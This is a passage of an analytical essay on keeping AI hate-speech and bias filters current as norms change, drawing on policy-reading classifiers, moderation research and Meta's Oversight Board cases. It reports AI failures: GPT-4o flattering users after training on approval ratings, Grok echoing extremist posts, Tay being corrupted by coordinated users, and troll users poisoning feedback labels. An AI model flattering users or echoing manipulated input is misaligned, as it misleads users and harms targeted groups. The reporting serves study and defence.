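The filter should now flag the same sentence but still pass a reply that quotes a 1962 newspaper editorial calling the founder "a homosexual". A word list could not make that exception, and a trained classifier would need new labels to learn it.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open version of its internal Safety Reasoner, for this kind of use. The model comes in two sizes. It reads a policy and a text, reasons about them, and gives a verdict in the format the operator requests. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short examples near the boundary. The policy should avoid words such as "usually", which cause confusion, and state which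 rule takes precedence if two can conflict. The model can handle about 10,000 tokens of policy, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 worked best.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to give the right verdict on all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on, and 32.5% for the general model on which the larger version is based. Accuracy on each individual policy can be much higher than these figures. A filter that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right on only 47% of texts if its errors were independent. The user guide still advises operators to try removing policies, because each extra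 one slightly reduces accuracy.

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially for complex risks. It also says the model is slow and expensive to run on everything. To limit the delay and expense of its own Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts to send to it, and sometimes lets it check text after the user has seen it.

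That arrangement can keep an old standard in force after the policy has changed. Suppose the fast classifier forwards 95% of openly hateful replies but only 10% of those that use "a homosexual", because its labels date from 2012. Even if the policy-reading filter applies the June rule perfectly, the system will catch only 10% of the replies it covers. To fix this, the operator would have to retrain the fast classifier, lower its threshold, or send every text that contains the word straight to the slower filter.

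### Wording and format

A filter that reads a written policy may also change its verdicts when an operator rewords a rule without intending to change the standard. For *Policy-as-Prompt*, researchers at Spotify gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same policies and had it sort 2,115 playlist requests from users, which moderators had already labelled, into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation. Policies with sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and long-winded ones gave the lowest. Accuracy also varied across plain text and data formats such as XML and JSON.

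The version with altered punctuation and the concise version had almost the same accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), yet they led to different decisions on some requests. Each version made about 445 errors. If the errors were the same, the decisions could match on nearly every request, but if none overlapped, the decisions would differ on about 890 requests, or 42%. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that an edit was harmless, and an operator has to compare the decisions request by request.

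Adding facts and examples to the policies improved average accuracy, though not equally for every category. Long-winded policies did poorly, probably because extra words around an existing rule, unlike new examples, don't give the model more information about what the rule covers.

### Whether models follow a changed rule

A language model has usually learned some idea of hate or bias before it sees any policy. If a new rule conflicts with that idea, the model may keep giving its old verdict. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of guard models built at Ant Group to reduce this problem. The training data pair the same text or image with different rules. The researchers widen a rule, narrow it or add an exception, then relabel the example, so the model can't succeed by memorising which content is bad.

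The test of changed rules has 2,000 examples in four equal groups. The table shows accuracy for the version that reasons through each rule before answering, a faster version, and two general models.

| Model | Unsafe under old and new rules | Safe under old and new rules | Newly allowed | Newly banned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.4% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 38.0% | 64.65% |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking | 64.8% | 93.2% | 73.6% | 51.8% | 70.85% |
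| SingGuard, fast | 76.4% | 89.2% | 68.0% | 54.2% | 71.95% |
| SingGuard, reasoning | 75.8% | 91.6% | 72.2% | 57.0% | 74.15% |

SingGuard scored 74.15%, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 50% for a filter that called everything safe. SingGuard did much better than Qwen3-VL-8B on newly banned content but slightly worse on newly allowed content, and it still missed 43% of what the new rules prohibited. It beat a larger general model that also reasons by only 3.3 points. Language models wrote and checked the test rules, and the training rules came from a similar process, so rules written by an operator may be harder for SingGuard to apply.

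The reasoning version also took longer, at 7.28 seconds per example compared with 0.43 for the fast version. A mixed version, which reasons only when its confidence in its first answer is low, averaged 73.8% and took 0.67 seconds.

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested ordinary models on hate speech. They first asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to decide, without any criteria, whether to remove or allow each of 500 tweets. The prompt they print for this step calls each text a "health claim", which may have affected the first verdicts. They then gave the models a permissive rule, which bans only explicit dehumanisation, and a strict one, which bans anything that could be considered offensive. They counted how many of the tweets each model had first removed were allowed under the permissive rule, and how many it had first allowed were removed under the strict rule.

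By this measure, Llama's verdict changed on 50.9% of the tweets under the permissive rule and 48.0% under the strict one, and Mistral's changed on 73.4% and 58.1%. Barreto and colleagues conclude that the models' earlier training often makes them less responsive to an operator's instructions.

Their count includes many tweets for which the correct decision is the same under both rules. According to their labels, tweets classed as hate speech should be removed even under the permissive rule, and tweets classed as neither hateful nor offensive should be allowed even under the strict one. Their percentages for each class let us separate these tweets from those for which the decision should change.

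| Model and rule | Verdict changed where the label required it | Verdict changed where the label did not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, permissive | 156 of 227 (69%) | 34 of 146 (23%) |
| Mistral, permissive | 222 of 265 (84%) | 82 of 149 (55%) |
| Llama, strict | 24 of 28 (86%) | 37 of 99 (37%) |
| Mistral, strict | 13 of 14 (93%) | 37 of 72 (51%) |

By this count the models followed the rules much more often, but they also changed too many decisions. Given the permissive rule, Mistral allowed more than half of the hate-speech tweets it had first removed. The labels are only a rough guide, since a strict rule to remove anything doubtful may well cover some tweets that annotators thought inoffensive. The strict rows also contain too few tweets to show much about genuine conflicts.

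The same distinction changes how to interpret a surprising fine-tuning result. Barreto and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on tweets labelled under each rule, and Llama's rate of changed verdicts under the strict rule fell from 48.0% to 21.3%. By the researchers' own labels, training made the filter more accurate, because nearly all of the fall came from harmless tweets. The adapted model removed only 5 of the 99 tweets it should have allowed, down from 37, and still removed 22 of the 28 it should have removed.

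In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested whether definitions help by running a range of models on four English hate-speech datasets, with and without each dataset's own definition. The definitions differ a good deal. One excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. An insult aimed at white men could therefore be acceptable under the first and hateful under the second.

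Supplying the definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. Agreement with the dataset's labels improved significantly in 29% of the comparisons between models and datasets, and worsened significantly in another 29%. Some of the disagreement between verdicts and labels may come from annotators who did not follow the definition closely. For one dataset, the researchers used a definition from earlier work because the original was unclear.

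Paschalides and colleagues also split each definition into smaller questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers with a fixed rule. This helps an operator see which part of the standard produced a verdict. But the split improved accuracy significantly in only 20% of comparisons and reduced it in about 37%. The effects were sometimes large. One small model's F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.58 on one dataset, while another's fell from 0.73 to 0.39 on a different dataset.

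Chance and Chang found in *Policy Over Purpose* that, for reclaimed slurs, where the verdict depends on who is speaking, definitions changed guard models' stated reasons more than their decisions. An operator who reads only the explanations could easily conclude that a new rule is working. If the June rule makes a filter mention the noun "homosexual" in its explanation but the filter still passes the reply, users will see no difference.

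Explanations can mislead for other reasons too. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may include invented content that doesn't match the policy it received. Bai and colleagues noticed that when a model gives a quick verdict before it reasons, the reasoning may only justify that verdict. They reduced the problem by leaving the first word of the answer out of the final stage of training, so that this stage didn't reward the model for defending its first guess.

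### Grok in July 2025

Editing instructions in a live system can also do sudden damage. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology on July 12, xAI blamed an update to the software that passes instructions to the chatbot, not the underlying language model. The update had restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. These instructions were active for about 16 hours and, according to xAI, led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts.

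A day before the posts, The Verge had reported a separate change to Grok's published instructions, a new line under which Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed that line on July 8. Because the two changes came so close together, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, and only xAI has given a detailed account of the cause.

These instructions were for a chatbot, but instructions to a bias filter carry a similar risk. None of the sentences mentioned Jews or Hitler, yet an instruction about tone affected replies on subjects its writers may never have considered, and it reached users too quickly for a tester to find the problem. Because the instructions were easy to edit, xAI could also remove them without retraining the model.

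### Testing an edit before it goes live

An operator can test a live edit before releasing it and still keep most of the speed. The OpenAI guide suggests first running a revised policy on sample content to find definitions that are too broad. The operator can also score a control set under the old and revised policies and, as with an offline update, separately count the texts that the new rule affects.

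Suppose the control set has 2,000 texts, and the June rule changes the correct label of 100. After the edit, the filter changes its verdict on 70 of those 100 and on 38 of the other 1,900, or 2%. At those rates, if the filter checks 20,000 replies a day and only 20 of them use the noun, it will correct about 14 verdicts a day and change about 400 others. Some of those 400 changes may be improvements, so somebody should read a sample. Scoring the set twice under the old policy would show how many verdicts change without an edit.

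If the side effects are too large, the operator can reword the rule or add an example and test again. It helps to make one change at a time. *Policy-as-Prompt* recommends recording every change to the wording and format, along with the reason for it. Each entry should include the full policy text so that the operator can restore an earlier version.

Scoring 2,000 texts one at a time at SingGuard's speeds takes about 22 minutes in the mixed version and four hours in the reasoning version. In the earlier example of an ordinary word that became an insult overnight, a four-hour test would add about $340 to the losses, compared with $28,000 for a two-week offline update.

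## When filters learn from users and influence them

A company with millions of users seems to have a constant supply of fresh judgements. If readers come to dislike a term, more of them will click thumbs-down or report the reply, and the company could update its filter the same day. The British developer had to pay people to relabel her posts, while clicks would cost her almost nothing. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which presents a public chatbot from Meta, also argues for learning from ordinary users, because paid labelling is hard to scale up and may not reflect what those users care about.

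Online learning of this kind can be very simple. For each phrase, a filter could keep an estimate m of the share of readers who find it biased, and revise the estimate every day:

m_new = (1 − λ) × m_old + λ × f

Here f is the share of that day's ratings that object to the phrase, and λ is the weight of the newest ratings. With λ = 0.05, today's ratings make up 5% of the estimate, and older ones make up the rest. (CAP-TTA also changes weights in service, but its signal comes from fixed classifiers, not from users.)

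### Who clicks, and what a click means

The estimate is only as good as f, and the people who click may differ from those who don't. Some evidence of this comes from paid raters. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study in which models trained on human ratings moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and away from those of older and religious adults. Volunteers who press a button could be even less typical than paid raters.

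A high approval rate can hide a small group's objection, even when the sample represents users perfectly. Suppose 1,000 readers rate a reply that calls someone "a homosexual". Fifty of them are gay, and 40 of those dislike the reply, as do 95 of the other 950. The approval rate is 86.5%, so a system that learns from approval will keep using the noun, although 80% of the gay readers object to it.

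A thumbs-down also doesn't show what was wrong, since the user may have found the answer biased or just too long. Ratings, like complaints, miss bias that users can't see, such as the unequal career advice.

### Tay

Some users give bad feedback on purpose. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users began sending it racist and misogynistic messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack.

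It is unclear how much of this Tay learned while deployed. Microsoft said at the time that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016). But many of the worst tweets came from users who told Tay to repeat after them, which a program can do without learning anything. Other tweets are harder to explain that way. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. It could have picked that up from users that day or from its original training data, and Microsoft has not published enough to settle the question. Grok's posts in July 2025 show that a chatbot can also echo users' extremism because of its instructions, without any retraining.

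Tay is therefore good evidence that people will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but weaker evidence about online learning. Tay was also not a bias filter. How much abuse a system receives also depends on where it runs. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had by then held more than 40 million conversations without a major reported incident.

### Separating helpers from trolls

If bad feedback comes mostly from certain users, a developer could try to identify them and ignore their labels. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this with the SafetyMix benchmark. They took sentences that paid workers had labelled safe or unsafe, and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half the users were helpers, who labelled correctly, and half were various kinds of trolls. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200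 of these labels and tested it on 1,000 clean ones.

Their most successful defence has three steps:

1. Split the training data into parts. For each part, train a classifier on the others and have it predict the labels.
2. Discard every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
3. For the remaining users, discard the individual labels that disagree, and train the final classifier on what is left.

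The table shows the final classifier's error rate, with errors on safe and unsafe sentences counting equally. The second column shows what that rate would be if the developer knew exactly which labels were bad.

| What the trolls do | Bad labels all removed | No defence | Discard suspicious labels | Discard suspicious users and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 8% | 31% | 19% | 12% |
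| Call everything safe | 6% | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Call everything unsafe | 5% | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Label carelessly | 6% | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Submit only subtle abuse and call it safe | 5% | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Looking at users as well as labels helped a great deal against most trolls, because a person who gives one bad label tends to give others. The "gaslight" trolls in the last row are the worrying case for a bias filter, because they send abuse that contains no swear words and mark it as safe, much as a group of users might do with politely worded stereotypes. Against these trolls, no defence that Ju and colleagues tried did better than using all the labels, and most did worse.

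The defence could also suppress a new norm. SafetyMix gives each sentence one fixed correct label, so a user who disagrees with the classifier is either a troll or mistaken. In a deployed system, that user may have changed their mind earlier than others. If a tenth of users start flagging "a homosexual", a classifier trained on everybody's labels will still predict that the phrase is acceptable, and the system will discard their flags as suspicious. Even in the benchmark, when trolls reversed their labels, nearly half of the examples that the combined method removed were not troll examples.

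Ju and colleagues also studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. On a sample of 527 messages, a method that considered each user's other messages was again better at identifying the bad ones than a method that looked at each message alone. This tested detection, and the users had not labelled anything.

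BlenderBot 3 did not learn while in service either. Its makers use the phrase "continual learning", but a footnote explains that they train it in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on users' conversations and feedback while trying to exclude malicious users. People preferred it to the original, and it gave safer answers in difficult situations. This result is encouraging for offline updates that use live data. Ju and colleagues say they did not study what happens when a system goes through this cycle many times, so errors might build up or correct themselves.

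### Approval and the GPT-4o update

Sincere feedback can also cause problems. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

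OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of reply more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

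OpenAI released the new version after offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the positive numbers. A trial that measures user approval is unlikely to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to produce answers that users approve of.

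GPT-4o did not learn while in use either. OpenAI trained the update offline, tested it and released it as a new version, so it could go back to the old one in about a day. The case shows that user ratings can contribute to a bad update even when the update is reviewed. It is uncertain how much they contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment. OpenAI did not report any effect on bias. A model that learns to agree would probably agree with some users' stereotypes, but nobody has published a measurement for that version.

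*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) isolated the effect of approval more cleanly by training versions of a chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions and randomly assigning users to them. Moderate optimization raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7%, and aggressive optimization raised it by 28%. The training mostly changed the chatbot's personality, and the aggressively optimized version started ending conversations unnecessarily. Users' reactions conveyed little about qualities they weren't rewarding, which would include whether a reply was fair to some third group.

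### How old text can hold back new norms

A chatbot may also influence its users, if people who read and write with it every day get used to the standard it applies. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warn in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that language models could entrench views that social movements are trying to change, a risk they call "value-lock".

They argue that activists introduce new words and new ways of describing events, partly to challenge the dominant account. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and went back to write about earlier cases. A model trained before such a change learns the older account. Even a newer model may fail to reflect the change, because recent text is a small part of its training data and journalists often report violent protests but ignore peaceful ones.

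Cleaning the training data can make this worse. The developers of one large collection removed every web page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. The list includes "twink", a word that gay men use among themselves, so the rule also removed pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another. The remaining data has fewer examples of people reclaiming slurs. *Position* (2026) repeats this concern and adds that models tend to generate the views that dominated their training data. If developers then use the same tool to filter the data and evaluate the model, the evaluation won't reveal what is missing.

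*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes a possible feedback loop in which people pick up a model's wording and publish it, and later models train on that text. With the 2012 filter, a chatbot that isn't allowed to write "queer reading group" would suggest another name to everyone who asks for help with a poster. That would leave fewer friendly uses of "queer" for readers to see and for the next model to learn from.

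This argument is plausible, but Bender and colleagues did not measure whether any model has slowed a movement. In their Wikipedia example, a movement changed the text that models learn from, which is the opposite effect. Tomašev and colleagues cite experimental evidence that chatbots can change opinions. In one experiment, people's views shifted after they wrote with an opinionated model. In another, short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. But those models argued for a position or favoured one, whereas a filter usually leaves something out.

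Bender and colleagues also thought that even large companies could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That part of their objection is weaker now, as OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, though these adjusted an existing model rather than repeating its original training. The rest of their objection still applies, since somebody has to find text that represents the new view and check that the model has learned it.

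### A model of users and their assistants

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned this kind of influence into equations. They imagine that everyone has a personal AI assistant, and they represent a person's values as a point in space. V is the user's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the "environment", meaning the values that currently work best in that society. The assistant keeps a running average, just like the simple filter above:

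M_new = M + λ(V − M)

The user's values respond to four things:

V_new = V + s(N − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + a small random change

N is the average of the user's friends, s is the strength of their influence, and w is the rate at which people learn from the environment. α is called "alignment strength", but in the equation it is how strongly the assistant pulls the user back towards its picture of them.

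For example, on a single value the user might be at 0.5 (V), the assistant at 0.3 (M), the user's friends at 0.6 (N) and the environment at 0.9 (E). With the default settings (s = 0.05, α = 0.1 and w = 0.05), friends move the user up by 0.005 and the environment moves the user up by 0.02. The assistant moves the user down by 0.02, which cancels the environment's effect.

Now suppose the user's values move steadily by v at each step. The assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap, V − M, at each step, so

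new gap = (1 − λ) × old gap + v

The gap stops changing when the amount added equals the amount closed. That means v = λ × gap, or

V − M = v/λ

If v = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, the assistant is always 0.2 behind, which is how far the user moves in 20 steps. Doubling λ would halve the gap.

The user also lags behind the environment. In the long run both move at the same speed v, which requires the environment's pull on the user to exceed the assistant's backward pull by v:

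w(E − V) − α(v/λ) = v, and therefore E − V = v(α + λ) / (λw)

With w = 0.05 and the same v and λ, users whose assistants have no influence are 0.2 behind the environment. If α is 0.1, they are 0.6 behind, and their assistants are 0.8 behind. (Friends make no difference here, because they are all equally late.)

The gap between user and assistant is 0.2 in both cases because it equals v/λ, which does not depend on α. An operator who checks only whether the system agrees with its users would therefore see nothing wrong, even if the system had tripled the users' lag. The same could happen with a filter that readers find satisfactory partly because they are used to it. Comparing regular users with people who don't use the product might reveal the extra lag.

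### Sudden shocks

In simulations with 1,000 users, Tomašev and colleagues found that stronger alignment left people further behind a drifting environment. They then moved the environment suddenly by 0.8 and measured how long users' average "utility" took to return to 90% of its earlier level. Utility measures how close users and their assistants are to E. Recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1, which combined strong influence with an outdated picture of the user. Raising λ removed much of the delay.

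After a larger shock of 1.5, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 seemed to be trapped and kept using their assistants. "Trapped" may be too strong, because the researchers also prove that the effect of a shock always dies away eventually in the basic model, and this simulation stopped 120 steps after the shock. With the default values of λ and w, the equations imply that users with α = 0.5 would still have about 37% of their recovery left at that point, compared with 6% for those with α = 0.1.

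One variation of the basic model gives every assistant the same fixed set of developer values, C, which makes it a better fit for a bias filter. The influence of C on users doesn't fade. Users settle halfway between C and E if the assistant gives equal weight to C and the user's values, α is 0.1, and w is 0.05.

In another variation, the environment depends partly on what people think, as social norms do. If society adjusts to its members as fast as they learn from it, the environment moves at half the speed of the outside pressure for change when assistants have no influence, and at a third of the pressure's speed when α equals λ. This is the closest the model comes to value-lock, since the assistants slow the norm as well as the users.

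These results come from a model of personal assistants, not from deployed filters, and the researchers chose the model's rates without estimating them from data. The model also assumes that users should be at E. It defines utility as falling with distance from E, so anything that holds users back from E will look harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society can move in a bad direction, for instance by eroding human rights, and that attachment to older values might then protect people.

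### Fast and slow updates

An operator who learns from ratings has to choose λ, and the trade-off is easy to calculate for the running average. In this example, 25 readers rate a phrase each day, about half object, and the true share of objectors rises by 20 percentage points a year. The fourth column of the table shows the effect of a three-day campaign that raises the daily share of objections by 60 points.

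| Weight of the newest day (λ) | Lag behind the steady change | Typical random error | Error after the campaign | Days to register half of a sudden, genuine change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5 points | 0.7 points | 1.8 points | 69 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points | 8.6 points | 14 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 points | 3.3 points | 29.3 points | 4 |

Fast learning helps very little when norms change gradually. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.20 reduces the lag by less than one point, but lets a short campaign move the estimate by another 21 points. A slow average, however, would take too long to register a new insult that spreads in a week. A sudden genuine change and a campaign can produce the same ratings for the first three days, so the operator can't distinguish them by adjusting λ. The operator could instead use a fast average as an alarm and leave the filter unchanged until paid labellers have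 reviewed the texts.

More ratings would reduce the random error but not the error from unrepresentative users, which stays the same however many of them click.

A slow update also delays every change, whether or not it is an improvement. When the American attitude scores rose again after 2020, a filter that followed them closely would have become more tolerant of prejudice, and a slower one would have taken longer to do so. In the years before that rise, however, the slower filter would have kept older prejudices for longer.

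## Who sets the standard and approves a change

Surveys and labels can show an operator that readers' views have moved, but the operator still has to decide whose views the filter should follow. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of gay readers and 30% of other readers consider "a homosexual" biased. The operator could combine the two figures as

S = w × 0.80 + (1 − w) × 0.30

and have the filter flag the noun if S is at least 0.5. Here w is the weight of gay readers' views. If the operator sets w at 0.05, roughly their share of the readership, S is 0.325 and the filter passes the noun. Any w of 0.4 or more reverses the verdict. A larger survey would make the 80% and the 30% more precise, but it couldn't tell the operator what w should be.

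Some filter updates don't require anyone to set a new standard. In February 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, ruled on two posts that used monkey emojis to demean Black people. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy already prohibits comparisons between Black people and apes, so Meta's filters needed new examples but no new rule. Owono (2026) reports in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins* that Meta says it updates the training data daily. Daily updates are a reasonable way to handle changes in language, but a change in norms usually needs a new rule, which somebody has to approve.

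### Five authorities and one Polish word

"Murzyn" is a Polish word for a Black person. Before the European elections of June 2024, the far-right alliance Confederation used it in a Facebook meme that shows a Black man walking up behind Prime Minister Donald Tusk, with text announcing the arrival of "the murzyn from the immigration pact". Meta left the meme up, and a user appealed. The Oversight Board ruled against Meta in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), but a minority of the Board dissented. The case is a good test of who should decide, because the possible authorities disagree about the word.

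One possible standard is majority opinion. Words get their meaning from the people who use them, and a filter much stricter than its readers will block a lot of ordinary speech. A Polish majority might well have allowed "murzyn". TIME describes it as a racial epithet that is widely used to describe and address Black people, and Ohia-Nowak's article on the word's effects, *Słowo „Murzyn” jako perlokucyjny akt mowy*, notes that a number of white public figures call it neutral. Neither source is a poll, and the fact that ten users reported the meme, which had about 170,000 views, is little evidence of what the other viewers thought. Even a good poll would mostly record how the word sounds to people who are never called it.

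People called "Murzyn" have a different kind of evidence, since they know what happens when others use the word. Drawing on interviews with Black Poles in 2014 and 2020, Ohia-Nowak argues that the word's derogatory meaning depends largely on its effect on the recipient and less on the speaker's intention. Rabikowska describes a Black Polish girl whose placard at a Warsaw demonstration read "Stop calling me Murzyn". The Board's majority found it "especially compelling" that the group itself considers the term derogatory and harmful. If the group's view sets the standard, the filter should flag the word. But members of a group can disagree, and someone has to choose which of them to consult. Campaigns and interviews may also miss people who don't mind the word.

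Experts can trace how a word has been used across many speakers and periods. According to Rabikowska, the Council for the Polish Language advises against using "murzyn" in the media, official administration and schools. The main Polish dictionaries now mark it as offensive. Yet Notes from Poland reports that some prominent linguists defend the word. Accounts of its history also differ. The Board's experts said that it once meant "a slave", while Łaziński (2007), in *'Murzyn' zrobił swoje, czy 'Murzyn' musi odejść?*, describes a forgotten older meaning unconnected to slavery. Łaziński nevertheless wrote in another article that the word "ought to promptly disappear from public discourse". Advice to journalists and teachers also doesn't settle whether software should delete someone's post.

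The operator knows how a rule works on millions of texts and has to deal with its mistakes. Meta considered adding "murzyn" to its Polish slur list in 2023 but decided against it. It cited the word's historically neutral use and the risk that its similarity to other words would lead to wrongful removals. Linguists and campaigners could easily overlook that risk. But an operator also has commercial and political interests, and outsiders can't tell how much these influence a decision.

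Law has the advantage that its rules come from a public process and that people can challenge them. The Board applied the test for restrictions on speech in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: the rule must be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The treaty binds states, but Meta has committed to United Nations principles under which companies should respect human rights. The majority thought removal was necessary because repeated use of the word makes discrimination and violence more likely. The minority applied the same test but argued that the meme did not incite imminent violence, and that a theory of cumulative harm could justify almost any removal.

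The outcome was a compromise. The Board's ruling on an individual post binds Meta, but its recommendations do not, and Meta did not add the word to the slur list as the Board had asked. Meta instead classes "murzyn" as a proxy term, a word that stands for a protected group, in the appendix to a report that *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduced in March. An attack on "murzyni" therefore counts as an attack on Black people, but the word alone is acceptable. The Board's majority had said that Meta's rules would have allowed the meme without the slur. If so, a similar new meme could stay up.

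The five authorities can do different jobs, but none is good enough alone. The law can set limits, and the affected group can say what harm a word does. Linguists can check how widely the word is used in a hostile sense, and a survey of readers can show how much harmless speech a ban would block. The operator still has to weigh these and take responsibility for the result.

### Global, regional and personal standards

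Meta combines a global policy with slur lists for separate markets. A single global standard is easier to test, and it prevents a majority in one country from removing a minority's protection. But a bad decision affects everyone at once, and whoever writes the standard will bring their own culture to it. According to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, 95% of the people who use Meta's services are outside the United States.

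Regional standards make sense for words like "murzyn", but the operator has to define the region. In a recommendation reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, the Board asked Meta to explain whether a slur list covers posts written in a region, posts about that region, or everything users there see. A chatbot's operator faces the same question when a Polish speaker in Chicago asks the chatbot about Warsaw.

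A serious objection to following local opinion is that the local majority may itself be prejudiced. In a country where most people despise gay men, a filter trained on representative local labels would let insults against them through and might even flag friendly mentions of them. Defenders of regional standards can fairly answer that global rule-makers are prejudiced too, and that local people cannot vote them out.

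A partial solution is to set a global minimum standard that no region can lower and let regions add their own terms. Regions could still exempt a word's harmless senses, because an insult in one language may be an everyday noun in another. However, the company that maintains the minimum can weaken it. Meta, for example, reduced its own protections worldwide in January 2025.

User choice goes further and lets each person set the standard. Davani and colleagues found much larger differences between individuals than between regions, which fits this approach. A gay user could allow reclaimed slurs that another user would rather not see. But biased output can also harm people other than the user. A recruiter who turned off the filter could pass stereotyped summaries of applicants to a manager. Users may also miss bias that affects them. The woman who asks about data engineering can't choose fairer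 advice, because she can't see that hers is biased. Personal settings are therefore better for the wording a user reads than for how a system treats other people.

### Poibeau's case for disclosure

With so many possible standards, a company can't honestly promise a model without bias. Poibeau, in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, argues that to call something biased is to say it departs from a norm. Norms vary with culture, ideology and the individual, so a developer has no neutral position to return a model to. Debiasing also expresses a point of view, and people can use the same techniques to put an ideology into a model.

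Poibeau argues that developers should completely remove biases that break the law or basic ethical limits. Other biases reflect opinions, and weakening them may be enough. The right treatment also depends on the application, since a professional writing tool needs a different filter from a public chatbot. Above all, Poibeau wants companies to publish their filtering strategies, including those in private commercial systems.

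For the British developer, this would mean replacing "our forum is free of bias" with "we flag 'homosexual' as a noun for a person, except in quotations". Readers can check and dispute the second statement, and they can see later changes to it that a promise of neutrality would hide.

Disclosure does not settle which rule she should choose, though, and it does little for someone who dislikes the rule but has no other service to use. Publishing the full slur list would help people evade the filter, so an operator may reasonably publish only the criteria and some examples. Poibeau's proposals are also untested, and some draw on only a few expert interviews.

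### Meta's January 2025 revision

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced a revised hate-speech policy called "Hateful Conduct". The revision shows that an operator can change a standard overnight even when readers' views stay the same. The old policy prohibited insults that called people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or sexual orientation. The new one keeps this rule but exempts insults based on gender or sexual orientation. In the policy, Meta justifies the exemption by citing political and religious discourse about "transgenderism and homosexuality" and the common, non-serious use of words like "weird". A classifier that correctly flagged a post calling gay people mentally ill under the old policy was wrong to flag the same post under the new one.

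Meta also removed explicit bans on calling transgender people "it", on describing women as household objects, and on statements such as "I hate" followed by the name of a protected group. It moved accusations of lesser crimes to a part of the policy that does not protect migrants, so users may now write that most migrants are thieves. Meta kept other rules, including those against slurs and Holocaust denial. The policy covers users' posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and does not set the standard for other companies' chatbots.

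The Board criticised the procedure as well as some of the content. It said Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its regular process, and had published nothing about any earlier human-rights review. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and considered safeguards such as user reports (*Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle*, 2024, updated June 2025). Without a published assessment, outsiders can't judge how thorough Meta's assessment was.

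PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports that the Board also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy because rules must be "framed neutrally". The word is still there, so the standard itself contains a disputed term.

### American and European rules

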